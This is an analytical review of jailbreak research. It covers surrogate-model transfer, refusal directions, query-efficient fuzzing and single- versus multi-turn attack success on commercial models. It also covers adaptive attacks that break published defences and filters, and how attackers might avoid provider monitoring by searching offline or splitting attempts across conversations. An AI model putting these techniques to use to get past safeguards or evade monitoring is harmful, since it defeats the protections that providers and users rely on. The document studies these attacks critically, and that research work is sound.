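The researchers sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to every model, ten times each, and measured how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether it would succeed on another. The scores predicted success well for every pair of very similar models, but for only some dissimilar pairs. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for jailbreaks to transfer, but not necessary.

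Some of this pattern may come from comparing models in the same family, which often share much of their training data. That could make both their hidden states and their weaknesses similar. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights, but there were only six of these, and three of their 15 pairs compare different versions of Llama 70B.

Angell and colleagues also changed the similarity directly, which is stronger evidence. In each of three pairs of open models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The largest rise in similarity was from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model became more likely to work on the original, although the training data included none of the original's answers to harmful requests.

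The measured similarity doesn't fully explain this improvement, because it levelled off early in training while transfer kept improving. The researchers suggest that one layer's hidden states can't capture everything that affects a model's behaviour.

An attacker can't use the similarity measure to choose a surrogate for a closed model, since calculating it requires hidden states from both models. They could train a surrogate to imitate the target, but the experiment shows only that this works between open models of up to 27 billion weights.

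### The direction from harmful to harmless

xJailbreak, which rewards prompts for moving from the harmful to the harmless region of an open Llama model's hidden states, relies on a more specific assumption. Lee and colleagues assert that this direction is consistent across models, even though the positions of the two regions vary.

Lee and colleagues' evidence is a set of t-SNE plots in which harmful and harmless prompts form separate groups in Llama, Qwen and a small text encoder. The t-SNE technique places similar points near each other but does not preserve directions. The plots show that each model separates the two kinds of prompt, but a model could do this along any direction, and the paper does not measure how similar the directions are.

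Their attack results are an indirect test. The table compares the full system with both a version trained without the surrogate's score and random choice among the same rewrites.

| Target | Full system | Without the surrogate's score | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 36% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 63% | 73% |

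Removing the surrogate's score lowered success by 42 points on GPT-4o mini but by only 5 on Llama-3.1-8B, the target most closely related to the surrogate. If the score helped because the target resembled the surrogate, the drop should have been largest on Llama-3.1-8B. Without the score, the trained agent also did worse than random choice on every target, apparently because training on the rest of the reward led it to choose badly. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much the surrogate's information helped.

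### Correlated refusal scores

*Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, a March 2026 fuzzing study (fuzzing means testing a program with many altered inputs), compared how several open models ranked the same prompts. The researchers trained a probe on each model to score how strongly a prompt's hidden state indicated refusal, and ranked the prompts by those scores. The rank correlation between models was often close to 0.90 at the layers where refusal was easiest to detect. It averaged about 0.60 in the first layer and 0.85 in the last.

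Much of that agreement could come from telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, because the test included both. If half the prompts were harmful, and every probe ranked all of them above the harmless ones but ordered each group at random, the correlation would already be 0.75. With the same separation between groups, a correlation of 0.90 would imply only about 0.6 within each group. An attacker has to rank rewordings of a single harmful request, which differ even less than the prompts within a group, and the study doesn't measure agreement on those.

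The researchers also report that the main pattern of variation among harmful prompts was nearly the same in every model. The method may partly explain this. A model's hidden states usually share a large component, and the paper describes normalising the vectors but not subtracting their average. If the average remains, the main "pattern" is nearly the same for every prompt, and any two models will look alike.

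*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that a single direction summarised refusals of harmful requests about equally well in three open models (73.5 to 79.7% on the paper's measure). The models differed more in how they represented mistaken refusals of harmless requests. The directions for the two kinds of refusal were nearly parallel in Gemma-3 (cosine similarity 0.90) but less closely aligned in LLaMA (0.67). A surrogate may therefore be a better guide to refusals of plainly harmful requests than to refusals of borderline ones.

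Even within one model, a refusal direction may not apply to every prompt. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared 11 categories of refusal and found a distinct direction for each, although the directions for safety-related refusals were relatively close together. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the English refusal direction closely matched the Belarusian one but was almost perpendicular to the Bashkir one. The refusal signal for Bashkir was strongest around layers 35 to 40, but the English direction came from layer 30. Comparing two models at one fixed layer could similarly miss a similarity if their refusal signals are strongest at different layers.

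### How many queries a surrogate saves

The fuzzing study's attack, TriageFuzz, uses Llama-3.1-8B to estimate which parts of a prompt contribute most to refusal. It uses the target's replies only to check whether an attempt succeeded. Against six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, it succeeded on 88 to 96% of requests within 25 queries. It needed 18 queries to reach a 90% success rate on Gemma-7B, while the best competing method needed 62.

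The researchers also attacked three commercial models. The strongest competitor was PAIR, which rewrites prompts after reading refusals.

| Target | TriageFuzz, 10 queries | PAIR, 10 queries | TriageFuzz, 25 queries | PAIR, 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 49.5% | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 38.5% | 84% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.5% | 6.5% | 80.5% | 28% |

On these models, information from an unrelated open model was apparently more useful than the wording of the target's refusals. This is plausible because a standard refusal contains little information. But the two attacks also rewrite prompts differently, so the open model may not account for all of the difference in their results.

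A more direct comparison replaced the surrogate's guidance on which parts of the prompt to change with random choice, and kept the rest of TriageFuzz the same. On three open targets, success then rose more slowly with the number of queries, so the surrogate's guidance helped.

Replacing Llama with Qwen2-7B or Mistral-7B as the surrogate usually changed the success rate by only 2 to 4 points. The researchers conclude that many models share refusal patterns. Another possibility is that any competent model can identify the sensitive words in a harmful request. A control that identified those words without using hidden states would help distinguish the two explanations.

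The attack stopped as soon as a single automatic judge marked an attempt as successful, so the absolute success rates may be too high. The three commercial models are also old by late 2026.

### Single prompts against commercial models

*LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* tested attacks on 11 models, including GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with one prompt per request and without using a surrogate model's internals. An attack that disguised requests as code succeeded on 100% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, 51% to GPT-5 and 2% to o3. The success rate of another attack, which reversed text, ranged from 95% on DeepSeek-V3 to 0% on o3. Success on one commercial model therefore does little to predict success on another, though the differences partly reflect how well each model can decode the disguised text.

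The researchers' own attack, in which a helper model writes a detailed scenario around each request, had a success rate above 95% in several tests. GPT-4 judged the replies and counted any information that someone could plausibly misuse as a success, so the figure doesn't show that the answers were correct or practical.

They also placed a filter in front of each model, using a second copy of the same model instructed to look for harmful motives. The filter cut the average success of the code disguise from 61% to 2%. For requests phrased as questions about the past, it cut success only from 57% to 43%. The models could often detect an attack when instructed to look for one, even though they complied with it when asked to answer. The researchers didn't measure how often the filter blocked harmless requests, so its effect on ordinary users is unclear.

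### Cisco's tests of 15 closed models

The largest of these tests is *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), by two researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company. It compared the results of 30,090 single prompts with those of 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several turns.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
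| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Five Claude models | 2.2–3.6% | 11.2–16.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Every model failed on some of the multi-turn attacks, so an attacker doesn't need internal access to get replies that Cisco counts as successes. Success depended much more on the model than on the strategy. Averaged over all models, each of the five main strategies succeeded between 20% and 30% of the time, but each strategy's success rate differed by at least 79 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable models.

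It is harder to tell how much the attackers gained from reading replies. The multi-turn attacks did much worse than single prompts against Amazon's three Nova models. A well-designed multi-turn attack shouldn't do worse, because the attacker could always open with the best single prompt. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns. Cisco's researchers chose the prompts partly for their effectiveness, and the two collections may differ in difficulty.

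Extra attempts could also explain part of the increase on other models. If a multi-turn attack amounted to five independent tries at the single-turn rate, it would succeed 63% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 13% on GPT-5.4 and 10% on Claude Opus 4.5. The measured rates were 73%, 25% and 11%. Extra attempts alone would then explain nearly all of the result for Claude Opus 4.5 and about half of it for GPT-5.4. However, tries at the same request are rarely independent, so extra attempts probably explain less than this.

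*SEMA-Auto* (2026) raises the same problem and avoids it by scoring only the last turn of a conversation. *MT-JailBench* notes that one multi-turn attack can outperform another simply because it has a larger search budget.

Multi-turn averages can also depend heavily on one technique. In *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that make payments, one family of attacks caused an unauthorised payment in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Extra turns made little difference for the other families.

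Cisco's judging method limits what can be concluded from its figures. Conley and Chang used success labels from an earlier Cisco process and did not recheck them. They don't say how much of that process was automatic or how often reviewers agreed, and they warn against reading the rates as the true frequency of harm.

The multi-turn rates are also less precise than you would expect from the number of attacks, because the roughly 466 attacks on each model came from only about 97 conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, the 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points if all the attacks are independent, and about 9 if attacks in the same conversation always succeed or fail together. The difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 is far larger than either margin, but the ranking of the Claude models is uncertain.

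Turning reasoning on roughly halved the multi-turn success rate on Grok 4.1 Fast, so prompts tuned with it off may work much less well.

Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts and filters that companies add to their products. Chang said in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that such safeguards "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". An earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models found that multi-turn attacks succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, so the pattern isn't specific to closed models.

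### Attacks adapted to a defence

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers time to adapt to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and the team checked the successes by hand to rule out judging errors.

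Many of the original evaluations reused fixed collections of old attacks. Such attacks succeeded about 1% of the time against two defences that mark or repeat parts of the prompt, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injected instructions, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

Some of these attackers saw more than text. The automated search against filters that classify prompts received each filter's confidence score as well as its decision. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters, including Google's proprietary Model Armor with Gemini 2.5 Pro behind it, and 71% of the time against the fourth. These results don't show what an attacker could do with only the final reply.

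Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker who can't see inside the model. Against MELON, a defence that runs the model twice and compares its actions, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition, where participants test a system by trying to break it. They succeeded in every scenario, with limited information and feedback. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively reached 100%. This shows that reading text and thinking about it can be enough for a successful attack, but not that a typical person beats the search, because the 100% reflects the best result among hundreds of people.

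### The missing comparison

Successful attacks on closed models show that text alone is sometimes enough for an attack to succeed, but not how much the lack of internal access hinders the attacker. To measure that, researchers would have to attack the same target twice, with the same requests, budget, safeguards and judge, and provide hidden states or gradients in only one of the two attacks. Only the developer could run this comparison on a closed model.

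Nasr and colleagues compared gradient-based attacks with text-based search. Both succeeded almost every time, but one could still have required much more effort than the other. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all.

Niloy and Rahaman tested only the text version on their seven open models, although they could have run both. They sent each model 250 fixed prompts and sampled one reply to each. A judge model rated 29% of the replies as at least partly harmful, but only 2.6% as fully harmful. The stricter definition cuts the apparent success rate by more than 90%. If two studies defined success differently, that difference could easily outweigh the effect of internal access.

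### What the provider can see

A person attacking an open model on their own computer can make a million failed attempts without anyone noticing, but every attempt on a closed model reaches the provider. The provider can limit how many queries an account sends, link accounts through payment details or network addresses, and look for long series of nearly identical prompts. This gives an attacker a reason to use fewer queries even when each costs a fraction of a cent.

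Suppose that each query independently has a 1% chance of getting an attacker's account suspended. An attacker who needs 25 queries has a 78% chance of finishing, one who needs 100 has a 37% chance, and one who needs 1,000 has a 0.004% chance. Kaneko and Baldwin's attackers needed about 100 queries with logits and 1,000 with answer text alone, so in this example losing the logits would cut their chance of finishing from about 37% to 0.004%. With real monitoring, the risk per query would probably rise as similar prompts accumulated, making long searches even less likely to finish.

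Attacks that use only whether each query was refused tend to produce a long series of queries. A surrogate model lets the attacker do much of the search where the provider can't see it. Zou and colleagues' suffixes, for example, required only a few queries to the commercial models per request.

A filter for harmful requests would have had nothing to detect in Angell and colleagues' experiment, because the imitating model learned from answers to harmless instructions. But collecting 52,000 answers from a commercial model would create an unusual amount of traffic, which a provider could look for.

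Published evidence on whether account monitoring works is thin. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* notes that repeated failed jailbreaks can lead to slower service or suspension, but doesn't measure how often this happens. In the clearest example, account restrictions stopped Yoon and colleagues from training TrailBlazer on commercial models. This shows that providers stop some long searches, but not what share they stop or how quickly. Nasr and colleagues told the providers about their competition in advance, so its success doesn't show that someone who gave no notice could have sent the same prompts without being stopped.

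Researchers have studied monitoring within a single conversation more closely. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes several defences that read the whole conversation, because an attacker can spread a harmful request over messages that each look harmless. Many of them reduce the conversation to one risk score, and the paper cites an analysis showing that an average of the per-turn scores can't be sufficient. One dangerous turn among twenty harmless ones barely changes the average. These defences also wouldn't detect an attacker who starts a new conversation for every attempt, unless the provider links them.

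Connecting similar prompts to detect attacks risks false alarms. Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of which belong to attackers, and its monitor catches 90% of attackers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 attackers and about 100,000 innocent users, including developers who sent many similar prompts to test their own products. Only about 8% of flagged accounts would belong to attackers, so the provider would need further evidence before suspending them.
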